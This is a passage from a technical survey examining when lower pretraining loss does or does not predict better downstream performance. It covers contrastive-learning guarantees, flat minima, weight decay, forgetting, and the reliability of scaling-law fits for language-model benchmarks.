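These experiments used small networks and half-digits. Chen, Ou and colleagues (2024), in *Mutual Information Multinomial Estimation*, ran a related test on CIFAR-10 with a much larger network, a ResNet-50. Their variant of SimCLR put 90% of the weight on a new estimate of the information between the encoder's outputs for two views, and 10% on the usual InfoNCE loss. Its estimated information was higher than standard SimCLR's, but its linear-probe accuracy was significantly lower. Accuracy also kept rising after the estimated information had levelled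 off. This is weaker evidence than the invertible encoders provide, because the curves come from one typical run and the variant also gave InfoNCE less weight. Ryu and colleagues (2025) similarly found that a more accurate estimator didn't produce better encoders.

### When a low loss does guarantee a good linear head

Several theorems do connect a low loss to a good linear head. Each assumes a structure that rules out cases like the XOR example.

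Ouyang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Projection Head Is Secretly an Information Bottleneck*, credit Arora and colleagues (2019) with the first guarantee of this kind for contrastive learning. The main assumption is that the two matching views are independent draws from the same class. Take InfoNCE with one wrong candidate and dot products as scores, and let m be the probability that the wrong candidate happens to come from the same class as the true match. For an example x, the loss is

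$$\ell\big(f(x)\cdot(f(x^+) - f(x^-))\big), \qquad \ell(v) = \log_2(1 + e^{-v})$$

where x⁺ is the true match and x⁻ the wrong candidate. Since ℓ is convex, replacing f(x⁺) and f(x⁻) by the average representations of their classes can only lower the average loss. What remains, when the classes differ, is the log loss of a linear head whose weights are those class averages. When the classes are the same, the averages cancel and the loss is 1 bit. Therefore

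$$L_{\text{linear}} \;\leq\; \frac{L - m}{1 - m}$$

where L<sub>linear</sub> is the head's average loss at telling two randomly chosen classes apart. With ten equally common classes, m is 0.1, and a contrastive loss of 0.28 bits guarantees a linear loss of at most 0.2 bits. The error rate is then at most 20%, because every mistake costs at least 1 bit. This is the kind of guarantee that an engineer would want, but two crops of one photograph share far more than their class.

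*Predicting What You Already Know Helps* also relies on views that are nearly independent once the label is known. In the exact case, the best prediction of S under a squared loss is

$$\mathbb{E}[S|X] = \sum_t p(t|X)\;\mathbb{E}[S|T=t]$$

If the representation is this prediction, it is an average of one fixed vector per class, weighted by the class probabilities. A linear head can recover those probabilities exactly if the vectors are linearly independent.

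For language models, the structure can come from the task. *Learning Representations through Token Prediction* (Wang, 2026) describes a result by Saunshi and colleagues for classification tasks that can be rephrased as completing a sentence. For example, a film review can be scored by adding "This film was" to the end and subtracting the probability that the next word is "bad" from the probability that it is "good". This score is linear in the predicted probabilities. If every word's weight is between −1 and 1, Pinsker's inequality implies that the average error in the score is at most √(2 × excess loss), with the loss in nats. An excess loss of 0.02 nats on such prompts would therefore change the score by at most 0.2 on average. The head here takes the predicted probabilities as input, and these are a nonlinear function of Z, so extending the argument to a head on Z itself requires further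 assumptions.

HaoChen and colleagues (2021) avoid the assumption of independent views. As Ouyang and colleagues note, they connect contrastive learning to factorising a matrix. Their loss is

$$L = -2\,\mathbb{E}\left[f(x)\cdot f(x^+)\right] + \mathbb{E}\left[(f(x)\cdot f(x^-))^2\right]$$

Up to a constant, this loss is the squared error in approximating a matrix that records how often two augmented images come from the same original. The assumption is that augmentation rarely links images of different classes, while chains of overlapping views link the images within a class. In the ideal case, no links cross between classes, every class is connected, and Z has one dimension per class. At the lowest loss, all images of a class then have the same vector and different classes have perpendicular vectors, so a linear head can classify every image correctly. If the images form 20 unconnected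 groups and Z has ten dimensions, the encoder must drop some groups, and the loss is equally low whichever ones it drops.

Wang proves a more general guarantee for token prediction. The task is to classify a token from its context, and Z is the vector from which a softmax layer predicts the token. With high probability, a linear probe trained on n labelled examples has an error rate that exceeds the best possible by at most

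$$C\left(\frac{c_1}{n} + \frac{2\epsilon}{\rho_0} + \frac{D^4B^4}{16} + c_2\,\delta\right)^{\frac{\beta+1}{\beta+2}}$$

Here ε is the excess pretraining loss, and ρ₀ is the least evidence about the classes that any context provides. D bounds the distance between embeddings of tokens that favour the same class, B bounds the length of Z, and δ measures the mismatch between the evidence from likely tokens and the true labels. β is larger when near-ties between classes are rarer, and C, c₁ and c₂ don't depend on n.

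The guarantee holds because tokens that favour the same class, such as place names, tend to occur in similar contexts. Accurate prediction then gives them similar embeddings, and the logarithm of their combined probability becomes nearly linear in Z. But the error bound doesn't fall to zero when ε does. D stays above zero unless the tokens favour their class without exception and have identical contexts, and δ doesn't depend on the pretraining loss.

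The conditions are also very strict, because they require the excess loss ε to be smaller than the frequency of the rarest token. In BERT's vocabulary of 30,000 tokens, that frequency is at most 1/30,000, so the excess loss would have to be below 0.00003 nats per prediction. Wang's simulation doesn't meet this condition. The rarest of its 48 token types has a frequency of at most 0.021, while the excess loss of the better architecture levelled off at 0.074. It does support the proposed mechanism, since distances between the embeddings of word groups had a rank correlation of 0.79 with differences between their contexts.

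Tinati and Tu (2026), in *On the Asymptotics of Self-Supervised Pre-training*, assume that the correct answer is a linear function of the features at the lowest pretraining loss. As both datasets grow, the extra error of a least-squares head then has one part that depends on the labelled data and another that shrinks in proportion to the number of pretraining examples per label. Once that ratio is large, more pretraining data barely helps. Their analysis also shows why some changes to Z are harmless. Rotating Z changes neither a loss based on dot products nor the predictions of the least-squares head. Mutual information, however, stays the same under every invertible map, including those that make a linear head predict poorly.

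### Which layer the head reads

How much a small head can extract also depends on where in the network it is attached. Contrastive methods, like Barlow Twins, usually compute the loss on the projector's output, P, and give the head the earlier vector, Z. Ouyang and colleagues note that Z works much better than P in practice. They prove a bound that simplifies to

$$I(Z;T) \;\leq\; I(P;T) + H(Z|P)$$

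so Z can hold more label information than P only to the extent that the projector discards something. They also prove that

$$I(Z;T) \;\geq\; I(Z;S) - I(Z;P) + I(S;T)$$

and conclude that a good projector should filter out whatever is irrelevant to the contrastive task. However, changing the projector on a frozen encoder can't change I(Z;T), so any benefit has to come from how the projector affects the encoder during training.

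To test this, Ouyang and colleagues trained SimCLR with projectors of different depths, widths and designs. Their estimates of both bounds correlated strongly with linear accuracy on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, although they had to use a substitute for mutual information. The lower-bound estimate includes the contrastive loss computed on Z instead of P. Because Z is the head's input, this loss may be more informative than the usual training loss, but the reported correlation is for the whole bound, not for this loss alone.

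Without a projector, the last layers of the encoder can play a similar role. Hong (2026), in *Conditional Predictive Sufficient Statistics for Visual Representation Learning*, analyses transformers that read an image patch by patch and predict the embedding of the next patch, which is only a linear function of that patch's pixels. The middle blocks have to gather information about the whole image to make the prediction, but the final blocks convert it into something that resembles a patch embedding and may discard the rest of the information. Hong tested this on MNIST with a small six-block network. Lower loss is better, and the minimum is −1 for the three losses based on embeddings.

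| Pretraining task | Final loss | Best block's accuracy | Output's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next embedding | −0.926 | 87.3% (block 2) | 77.2% |
| Next embedding, gradient also flows through the target | −1.000 | 60.0% (block 6) | 60.0% |
| Current embedding | −1.000 | 50.1% (block 4) | 45.6% |
| Next patch's pixels | 0.027 | 89.6% (block 2) | 87.1% |

The two runs with a perfect loss had the worst probe results. In one, the network could copy the current embedding, and in the other, the embeddings partly collapsed. The gap between the best block and the output was ten points for next-embedding prediction but only 2.5 points for pixel prediction, whose target isn't one of the network's own embeddings. On CIFAR-10, next-embedding prediction again did best in the middle blocks, at 32.2% compared with 28.2% at the output, while pixel prediction did best at the output.

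These were short runs with one seed, and on MNIST none of the encoders matched the 91.6% accuracy of a linear classifier on raw pixels. They still show that a choice made after pretraining can change accuracy by ten points without changing the pretraining loss.

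## Why encoders with equal or lower loss can transfer worse

Hong's ten-point gap came from moving the head to a different block after pretraining. Choices during pretraining, such as the number of steps or the strength of regularisation, can also raise or lower downstream accuracy while the loss barely changes. This is possible because the loss measures the model's predictions, while the head takes the model's internal vectors as input, and many settings of the weights can produce the same predictions with different vectors.

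### What equal predictions leave open

Suppose two models give every token the same probability on every input. A softmax output layer has one row of weights, w<sub>k</sub>, for each token k. Leaving out constant offsets, the log-probabilities of tokens k and 0 differ by (w<sub>k</sub> − w<sub>0</sub>)·Z. If the matrix D stacks these differences between rows, equal predictions mean that

$$D\,Z = D'\,Z'$$

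where the primes mark the second model. When the columns of D′ are linearly independent, Z′ is a linear function of Z, so a linear head can extract nothing from Z′ that it couldn't also extract from Z. If the same holds for D, the two encoders are equally good for an ideal linear head.

This argument fails when the vectors are longer than the vocabulary. A vocabulary of 200 tokens gives only 199 independent differences between logits, so if Z has 1,024 numbers, at least 825 directions in it have no effect on the output layer's predictions. The loss doesn't constrain what the encoder puts in those directions, but the head can use it. BERT's vocabulary has far more tokens than its vectors have numbers, but masked prediction doesn't score the vectors at unmasked positions, which the head may also use. Fine-tuning also starts from the weights of every layer, so two encoders that produce identical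 vectors can change in different ways when trained on the same labelled data.

### Three ways to reach the same loss

To compare encoders at nearly equal losses, Liu and colleagues generated text from three sources whose probabilities they could compute. The first was a random grammar with 200 words and 50 hidden symbols, which builds sentences by repeatedly splitting symbols in two. The second was a hidden Markov model, which moves between 100 hidden states and emits a word from each. The third and most realistic was the 125-million-parameter version of OPT, a published language model, restricted to its 2,000 most frequent tokens. The lowest possible masked-prediction loss is 3.196 for the grammar, 3.758 for the Markov model and 1.865 for OPT. The downstream task for the first two sources is to predict a hidden symbol or state. For OPT, the tasks are sentiment classification and QNLI, which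 involves judging whether a sentence answers a question.

Liu and colleagues trained transformers with 2 million to 730 million parameters, and recurrent networks for the Markov text, until the loss converged. With further training, the accuracy of a 41-million-parameter encoder on a grammar task kept rising after its loss had levelled off. A 235-million-parameter encoder showed the same pattern on QNLI, though that result has no error bars.

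Larger models also transferred better at the same loss. Scaling up raised linear-probe accuracy by 6.9 points on the grammar text, 4.5 on the Markov text and 2.0 on OPT's text. The gain doesn't seem to come from the longer vectors that larger models give the head, because randomly projecting those vectors down to 512 dimensions didn't affect performance.

In the third method, Liu and colleagues deliberately trained an encoder to transfer poorly. They repeatedly fitted a linear head to one part of the labelled data, then updated the encoder to keep its masked-prediction loss low while raising the head's loss on another part. They also tested a look-up table, a hypothetical model whose representation is the list of true probabilities for each token, which gives it the lowest possible loss. The tasks in the results table are to predict which of 50 grammar symbols covers 32 tokens (A) or 16 tokens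 (B).

| Encoder | Pretraining loss | Task A accuracy | Task B accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal training, 235M parameters | 3.204 | 89.9% | 49.2% |
| Sabotaged, 235M parameters | 3.206 | 83.1% | 42.3% |
| Look-up table | 3.196 | 71.2% | 39.7% |

The look-up table has the lowest loss and the worst accuracy. On task B, even a normally trained model with 9 million parameters beat the sabotaged encoder. Saunshi and colleagues' guarantee for language models assumes that a linear head on the true probabilities can solve the task, but here a linear head on an ordinary transformer's vectors did much better than one on the true probabilities. This may be because a softmax model's vectors are linearly related to log-probabilities. Adding log-probabilities from several positions, unlike adding probabilities, combines independent evidence correctly.

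The sabotage needed labels from the downstream task, so it shows that a bad encoder can have a good loss but doesn't show that ordinary training is likely to find one. The results for longer training and larger models are more relevant to practice, but all of these encoders were close to the lowest possible loss, and Liu and colleagues say that getting that close on real large-scale data currently takes too much compute.

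### Why training drifts towards flat minima

Liu and colleagues attribute the differences to flatness, or how little the pretraining loss rises when the weights change slightly. They measure flatness by the trace of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the weights. The trace adds up the curvature along every weight, so a smaller trace means a flatter minimum.

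Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) computes each update from a small random batch, so the weights keep jittering even at a minimum. For a log loss, this jitter has a special form. Let g be the gradient of log p(S|X) for one example. When the model's probabilities are exactly right,

$$\mathbb{E}[g g^\top] = -\mathbb{E}[\nabla^2 \log p(S|X)] = H$$

because the probabilities always add up to 1, which makes the remaining term, the sum of their second derivatives, zero. The gradient noise is therefore strongest in the directions where the loss curves most.

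With a small learning rate η and one example per batch, the jitter settles at a variance of about η/2 in each curved direction. This raises the average loss by (η/4)Tr(H). If the minima form a connected valley, SGD can reduce this extra loss by drifting along the valley to where the trace is smaller. Liu and colleagues prove that, after K/η² steps and as η shrinks to zero, the weights θ follow the path

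$$\frac{d\theta}{dt} = -\tfrac{1}{4}\,\nabla_\Gamma\,\mathrm{Tr}\,H(\theta)$$

up to time K, where ∇<sub>Γ</sub> is the gradient along the valley Γ. A batch of B examples slows the drift by a factor of B, and halving the learning rate makes it take four times as many steps.

The theorem requires several assumptions:

- Training starts at a global minimum, where the predictions are exactly right.
- Every update uses fresh data.
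- The loss is smooth (three times continuously differentiable), and the minima form a smooth surface on which the Hessian's rank never changes.

The theorem covers plain SGD, but Liu and colleagues trained most of their encoders with AdamW, which rescales each weight's update. They tested the drift with SGD. After the loss converged, the trace fell, while accuracy rose by 1.6 points on a grammar task and 4.0 points on a Markov task.

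Flatter encoders also transferred better in the other comparisons. On a third grammar task, the normally trained encoder had a trace of 8.0 and an accuracy of 55.7%, while the sabotaged one had a trace of 19.3 and an accuracy of 50.2%. To compare models of different sizes, Liu and colleagues rewrote each small transformer as an equivalent large one by duplicating its weights. As the original model size increased, the trace fell from 19.8 to 12.6 and accuracy rose from 40.4% to 50.5%, at almost the same loss.

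### Does flatness cause better transfer?

These correlations don't establish that flatness improves a representation. Liu and colleagues prove a direct link only for a one-layer transformer pretrained to predict one hidden bracket in a toy language of matching brackets. The downstream task is to compute the difference between the numbers of the two bracket types in a string. A network with two neurons can solve the pretraining task by computing this difference. A network with many random neurons can also solve it, with large positive and negative contributions that cancel out, but this cancellation increases the trace. With probability at least 1 − 2<sup>−n</sup>, a head that fits n labelled examples on top of the flattest solution makes no errors on new strings.

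However, the two theorems can't be combined. The bracket result uses a squared loss that reaches zero, where every example's gradient is also zero, so SGD has no noise at the minimum to push it towards flatter solutions. The result describes the flattest solution but doesn't show that training would find it.

Flatness can also differ between networks that compute the same function. For example, an encoder might multiply its input by a, and an output layer might multiply the result by b. If the input is 1 and the correct output equals the input, the squared loss is (ab − 1)², and the trace of its Hessian at any minimum is 2(a² + b²). The trace is 4 when a = b = 1 and about 200 when a = 10 and b = 0.1, yet a linear head can use the larger representation just as well by dividing its weight by ten. Comparing flatness is therefore meaningful only between encoders with similar architectures and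 weight scales, and in some molecule models flatness doesn't predict transfer at all.

### Contrastive views that never overlap

A good encoder and a bad one can also have the same contrastive loss. HaoChen and colleagues' guarantee relied on chains of overlapping views to connect images of the same class. If no augmented view of one image could also have come from another, an encoder can map all views of each image to a vector unique to that image, without placing similar images near one another.

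For example, suppose an encoder maps two photographs of cats and two of dogs to the four corners of a square, one per corner. A linear head can separate the classes perfectly if the cats are at neighbouring corners, but it can classify at most three of the four images correctly if they are at opposite corners, which is the XOR pattern. When the images are equally common, the average InfoNCE loss is the same in both cases, because it depends on the set of vectors and not on which photograph has which vector.

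Liu and colleagues describe a 2022 paper in which Saunshi and colleagues studied this situation, calling it the "disjoint augmentation regime", and found that an encoder with the lowest possible contrastive loss can perform poorly downstream. In their experiments, subtracting each class's average vector from the representations of its images worsened downstream performance without changing the pretraining loss. The subtraction removes much of what a linear head would use to tell the classes apart.

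Because the loss doesn't distinguish between such encoders, which one training produces depends on the architecture and the training algorithm. Saunshi and colleagues found that, on modified images, a convolutional ResNet could transfer better than a vision transformer or an MLP-Mixer, which is built from fully connected layers. A plausible reason is that a convolutional network applies the same filters across the whole image, so it is less able to give similar images unrelated vectors. A more flexible network has more ways to reach the same loss with a poor arrangement of the classes. Liu and colleagues note that subtracting the class averages also effectively changes the architecture, whereas the encoder they deliberately made worse kept the same architecture.

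### Weight decay that raises the loss

Liu and colleagues used simplified text, but similar reversals occur in language models trained on ordinary corpora. In *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026) pretrained models with different strengths of weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step, and then fine-tuned each model on twelve tasks. The strength, λ, is usually 0.1. The table shows which tested λ gave the lowest pretraining loss and which gave the best average result on the six reasoning tasks.

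| Model | Training tokens per parameter | λ with the lowest loss | λ with the best fine-tuned result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2, 0.5B | 20 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Llama-2, 1B | 20 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Llama-2, 4B | 20 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| OLMo-2, 1B | 20 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| OLMo-2, 1B | 140 | 0.1 | 0.3 |

For the OLMo-2 model trained longest, validation loss was 2.6088 with λ = 0.1, 2.6208 with λ = 0.3 and 2.7064 with λ = 1.0. Both models with higher losses did noticeably better after fine-tuning than the λ = 0.1 model, although perplexity was about 10% higher with λ = 1.0 than with λ = 0.1.

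The advantage of stronger weight decay may already exist before fine-tuning. Han and colleagues trained linear probes on the frozen models to predict the sentiment of film reviews and the topic of news articles. Stronger weight decay generally gave higher accuracy at every layer and in all five groups of models. It also lowered the rank of the query–key matrices in attention (by roughly half at λ = 1.0) and reduced the gap between training and validation loss. Any of these changes might help fine-tuning, but the experiments don't show which does.

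In these experiments, lower loss still tended to go with better results, and extreme weight decay, such as λ = 10, could greatly raise the loss. Han and colleagues treat their correlations as only suggestive because each group had at most ten models. They also warn that for very large models or very long training runs, a clearly lower loss may help more than stronger weight decay.

### Depth and normalisation

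Architecture can also affect downstream performance when pretraining loss is the same. Liu and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Tay and colleagues in which a deep, narrow transformer did better downstream than a wide, shallow one with the same pretraining loss. In *Post-LayerNorm Is Back*, Chen and Wei (2026) compared two 3-billion-parameter language models, each trained on 250 billion tokens. One had 128 layers with vectors of 2,048 numbers, and the other had 512 layers with vectors of 1,024 (attention and feed-forward layers count separately). The wider, 128-layer model had a clearly lower training loss, but its average benchmark score was 52.2, against 52.3 for the deeper one.

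Results varied by task. The deep model scored higher on GSM-8K, a set of school maths problems (38.1% to 35.3%), while the wide model scored higher on HellaSwag (65.9% to 64.9%). The wide model led on eight of the 14 benchmarks and the deep model on six. The model with the lower loss therefore had no overall advantage, but the 0.1-point difference in average score is too small to show that it transferred worse.

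The learning rate complicates this comparison, since the deep model's peak rate was twice the wide model's. In a separate test, Chen and Wei trained the deep model at the wide model's rate, and it averaged only 49.4. At equal learning rates, the model with the lower loss would probably have outscored the other by almost three points.

A second comparison in the same work is better controlled. Layer normalisation rescales a network's internal vectors, and most current language models apply it before each layer's computation. Chen and Wei's design, KEEL, also applies it afterwards and strengthens the connection that carries each layer's input forward. They compared KEEL with a standard model of the same depth and width, using the same training data and learning rate. The standard model had a slightly lower training loss, but KEEL had the higher average downstream score, 50.5 against 49.5. This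 is one run of each design, and the scores come from prompting the models rather than from training a head. At higher learning rates, KEEL's advantage grew to about three points.

### Overtraining and forgetting

Sharpness can also affect fine-tuning directly. If fine-tuning moves an encoder's weights from a minimum by a small amount Δ, the pretraining loss rises by about

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\Delta^\top H\,\Delta$$

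so the same movement does more damage to a sharper model. Researchers call this rise in loss forgetting. It matters when the downstream task relies on knowledge from pretraining that the labelled examples don't teach again.

*(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* (2026) tests this prediction with a design that largely follows Springer and colleagues (2025), fine-tuning checkpoints from different points in pretraining for the same number of steps. At high fine-tuning learning rates, later checkpoints showed more forgetting. In SmolLM, a small language model, forgetting rose suddenly when the pretraining learning rate began to fall. Sharpness also increased at that point, and the model's internal vectors changed more during fine-tuning.

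In *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*, Watts, Li and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on StarCoder, a collection of computer code, to examine the trade-off between learning a new dataset and forgetting the old one. A moderate peak learning rate gave the lowest pretraining loss, but higher rates gave a better trade-off. Shortening the final period in which the learning rate falls also improved the trade-off, even when it raised the pretraining loss. These results agree in direction with Liu and colleagues' theorem, in which a higher learning rate speeds up the drift towards flatter minima. But some of Watts and Li's models had only 60 million parameters and trained on 192 billion tokens, or 3,200 tokens per parameter, over 20 times the longest training in Han and colleagues' experiments.

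*Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap* (2026), which compares two optimisers, accounts for the possibility that a model with lower pretraining loss can transfer worse. In one comparison, it fine-tunes the model with the lowest pretraining loss and also models pretrained at the next five higher learning rates. In its most aggressive fine-tuning runs, forgetting exceeded one nat.

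The risk from overtraining seems greatest when the final test differs from the labelled data. On the fine-tuned task itself, more forgetting doesn't necessarily mean worse performance. In *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training* (2025), models were trained on human preferences about chatbot answers. Longer pretraining lowered their loss on test data from the same source, but on a different chat dataset the loss levelled off or became slightly worse. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) reports a larger difference between two checkpoints of one model after the same training on mathematics. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, the checkpoint taken after 4.5 trillion pretraining tokens scored 36.3%, and the one taken after 4.9 trillion scored 29.8%. Further pretraining still improved results on tasks similar to the fine-tuning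 data.

Even models with matching scores after fine-tuning can respond differently to more training. In *Similar Models Learn Differently*, Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026) trained six branches from one checkpoint, varying only the last 500 million pretraining tokens. After identical fine-tuning, the branches scored within about a point of each other on instruction following, refusals and general capability. A further stage of identical training, with either preference data or reinforcement learning, then produced very different results across the branches.

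### Counting good solutions nearby

Instead of flatness, we could measure how many useful models lie close to an encoder's weights. *Neural Thickets* (2026) tests copies of a pretrained language model on a task after adding random Gaussian noise to all of each copy's weights. The solution density is the share of copies that do better than the original. If the density is 1%, a hundred random copies have a 63% chance of including an improvement, compared with about 10% if the density is 0.1%.

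Solution density, the share of nearby weight settings that improve performance on a task, is high in large pretrained models and tiny in untrained networks. Randomly changing the weights and combining the best resulting copies was competitive with standard reinforcement learning methods using the same compute. Solution density is more relevant to fine-tuning than pretraining loss is, because it measures improvement on the task itself. Flatness measures only how little pretraining performance drops when the weights move, and the loss is measured only at the current weights.

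Measuring density requires labelled examples or some other way to score the task, so it can't guide pretraining before the task is known. The result also depends on the amount of noise. Comparing large pretrained models with untrained ones doesn't show that density can rank two good checkpoints with similar losses, which is where an engineer would need an alternative to the loss.

That situation arose in *CantoneseLLM v2* (2026), which continued pretraining a 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model on Cantonese text. The model uses only about 3 billion of its parameters for each token. Across a range of learning rates, the run with the second-highest final training loss had the best benchmark average. However, its improvement over the original model was only 1.16%, so the choice between runs mattered little.

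### How large the effects are

Earlier BERT results give a rough idea of how much accuracy changes with loss. Across Devlin and colleagues' six models, MNLI accuracy rose by about 15 points for each nat decrease in loss. In Gordon and colleagues' pruning experiment, average accuracy changed by only about 4 points per nat at pruning levels up to 60%.

If the same rates applied to the OLMo-2 models, raising λ from 0.1 to 0.3 would lower accuracy by 0.04 to 0.2 points through its effect on the loss, and raising it to 1.0 would lower accuracy by 0.4 to 1.4 points. The rates come from different models and tasks, so these figures are only order-of-magnitude estimates. Still, they explain why reversals are easy to produce when losses are this close. KEEL's one-point advantage, or the two points that larger models gained on OPT's text, would be enough to cancel most of these drops.

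An encoder with higher loss is less likely to transfer better when the difference in loss is large. The biggest gap at nearly equal loss, about 19 points, came from a look-up table that nobody would use as an encoder, and sabotage produced gaps of 5 to 7 points. Model size made a difference of up to 10 points on the grammar text, but this usually helps the encoder with lower loss, since larger models tend to have lower loss too. Some of the accuracy gain in Devlin and colleagues' comparison may therefore come from size rather than loss. When Qin and colleagues varied model size and training data enough to produce large differences in validation loss, task performance still followed a single curve.

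## Evidence from language models

Most recent comparisons of pretraining loss with downstream performance concern large language models. In these studies, researchers rarely train a small head on an encoder. They usually prompt the model with a written question, often along with a few solved examples, and the output layer from pretraining produces the answer. In other studies, they fine-tune all the weights.

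Prompted scores are only partial evidence on the encoder question. The loss and the score come from the same output layer, so a link between them doesn't show that a new linear head could use the representation equally well. A model may also fail a prompted test because it can't follow the format, even though its internal vectors contain the answer.

Even with prompting, a lower pretraining loss doesn't automatically bring better answers. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, point out that a prompted score depends on the model's loss on the correct answer. The pretraining loss is an average over every token in the training text, and only a tiny part of that text may resemble the test.

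### Prompted models trained on the same corpus

The best evidence for a link between pretraining loss and downstream performance comes from the July 2026 runs of Qin and colleagues. The runs fell on a single curve when average accuracy was plotted against validation loss in bits per byte. The models had up to 600 million parameters and trained on 30 million to 30 billion distinct tokens, in some runs for up to 64 epochs. Other runs added as many as 16 paraphrases of each document, in formats such as a table or a list of questions and answers.

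The runs also followed one curve on each of the five tests in that average: LAMBADA (predicting the last word of a passage), HellaSwag, OpenBookQA (school science questions), and the reading tests RACE and SQuAD.

Models this small score close to chance on harder tests, such as GSM8K, TriviaQA and the programming problems of HumanEval. For these tests, Qin and colleagues measured how many bits per byte the model needs to encode the correct response when given the question. Each test also produced a single curve, but the curve relates two losses and doesn't show that any of the models could write a correct program.

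Qin and colleagues conclude that validation loss is "a sufficient statistic for downstream capability". This claim is too strong for plots from one corpus and one architecture, with no correlation coefficients. They also tuned the learning rate and weight decay for the lowest validation loss, so their runs barely test settings that raise the loss but improve the model.

Similar curves had already appeared in 2024 with larger models. Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2024), in *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks*, trained 104 models with 11 million to 6.9 billion parameters on three web corpora. For each corpus, they related the average share of wrong answers to the validation loss L by

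$$\mathrm{Err}(L) = \epsilon - k\,e^{-\gamma L}$$

with ε, k and γ fitted to the data. They then predicted the error of a 6.9-billion-parameter model in two steps, first extrapolating its loss from smaller models and then converting the loss into an error. The table gives the relative error of these predictions.

| Training corpus | Average of 17 tasks | ARC-Easy | LAMBADA | OpenBookQA | HellaSwag |
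|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4 | 0.14% | 29.0% | 15.0% | 16.8% | 79.6% |
| RedPajama | 0.05% | 5.2% | 14.4% | 8.4% | 25.7% |
| RefinedWeb | 2.94% | 26.1% | 16.6% | 1.9% | 82.0% |

The average across tasks is far easier to predict than the result on any single task, presumably because errors in opposite directions cancel. Some of the predictions' accuracy is also luck. When Gadre and colleagues left one 1.4-billion-parameter model out of the fit, the relative error of the prediction for RedPajama rose from 0.05% to 10.64%. They also chose the 17 tasks, from a set of 46, on which a 154-million-parameter model already beat chance by at least ten points. This favours tasks on which scores improve early and steadily.

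Du and colleagues trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on one corpus of English and Chinese text. On 12 prompted tests, the rank correlation between training loss and score ranged from −0.80 to −0.996, where a negative value means that lower loss goes with a better score. These correlations come from roughly 200 checkpoints of only three training runs, so they partly reflect that loss and scores both improve during training. Better evidence comes from 28 smaller models that the team trained from scratch, each for a set number of tokens between 33 and 500 billion. When plotted against loss, their final scores also largely fell on shared curves, regardless of model size.

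On four of the 12 tests, however, scores stayed at chance until the training loss fell to about 2.2, and then began to rise. These tests were GSM8K, its Chinese translation, and two collections of exam questions, MMLU and C-Eval. The 28 smaller models all scored close to chance on them, so even a large difference in loss between two of these models made no practical difference to their scores.

### How accuracy scores hide a smooth trend

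Researchers call an ability "emergent" if small models lack it and it appears suddenly at some scale. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a dispute over whether these jumps are real or result from how researchers score the answers. Schaeffer and two colleagues argued in 2023 that they result from the scoring. In a passage quoted in *Emergence* (2025), they report that such abilities "evaporate with different metrics or with better statistics".

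Their simplest case is a test that accepts only a perfect answer. As Gadre and colleagues restate it, a model with perplexity PP gets an answer of ℓ tokens completely right with probability of about PP<sup>−ℓ</sup>. At a loss of 1 bit per token, the chance of a perfect ten-token answer is about 0.1%, and every further drop of 0.2 bits multiplies it by four. The first such drop adds only 0.3 percentage points, while the drop from 0.4 to 0.2 bits adds almost 19, so the score seems to jump even though the loss falls steadily.

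Exact scoring distorts the curve but keeps the models in the same order. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) explain in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* that multiple-choice scoring can also change the order. The scoring software takes the probability that the model gives each option, out of everything it might have written, and rescales these probabilities so that they add up to 1. It counts the answer as right if the correct option has the largest share. The result therefore depends as much on the probabilities of the wrong options as on that of the right one.

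Suppose that a test asks for the capital of Australia and offers Canberra and Sydney. The table shows four invented models.

| Model | Probability of "Canberra" | Loss on "Canberra" (bits) | Probability of "Sydney" | Canberra's share | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 6.6 | 0.5% | 67% | Right |
| 2 | 2% | 5.6 | 3% | 40% | Wrong |
| 3 | 4% | 4.6 | 3% | 57% | Right |
| 4 | 8% | 3.6 | 10% | 44% | Wrong |

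The loss on the correct answer falls by exactly one bit from each model to the next, yet the models' answers alternate between right and wrong. This could happen because a better model learns that the name of an Australian city should come next, which makes both options more likely. Over a whole test, many such reversals cancel, unless further training makes the same kind of wrong answer more likely across many questions.

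Schaeffer and colleagues tested five families of models on twelve benchmarks and, for each question, correlated the model's score with pretraining compute. On ARC-Challenge, the correlation exceeded 0.75 for about 90% of the questions when the score was the log-probability of the correct option. That share fell to 40% when the probabilities were rescaled over the options, and fell further when each answer was scored as right or wrong. These figures show how scoring obscures a smooth trend, but they don't directly measure the link between loss and accuracy, because the study used compute rather than loss.

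A smoother score doesn't always remove the jump. Du and colleagues found the same threshold, near a loss of 2.2, when they replaced accuracy on MMLU and C-Eval with either the probability of the correct answer or the Brier score, which is the squared error of the predicted probabilities. Before the threshold, the Brier score improved only towards 0.75, which a model gets by giving all four options equal probability. Schaeffer and colleagues also found that the Brier score didn't restore predictability, since it too depends on the wrong options. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of the dispute, concludes that continuous scores smooth out some jumps and leave others.

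### How often the fits hold

Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, reanalyzed all 46 tasks in Gadre and colleagues' data. On only 18 of them (39%) was performance close to a straight line when plotted against a transformed loss, such as its exponential. On the other 28, as the loss fell, performance got worse, changed direction, rose abruptly, showed no trend or was too noisy to fit.

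Despite this low share, loss may still be informative about some of the other 61% of language tasks. The 46 tasks include many on which models of this size barely beat chance, which is why Gadre and colleagues had set most of them aside. Where scores rise abruptly, the model with the lower loss can still be the better one, even though extrapolation fails. Only the tasks on which scores fell or changed direction are counterexamples.

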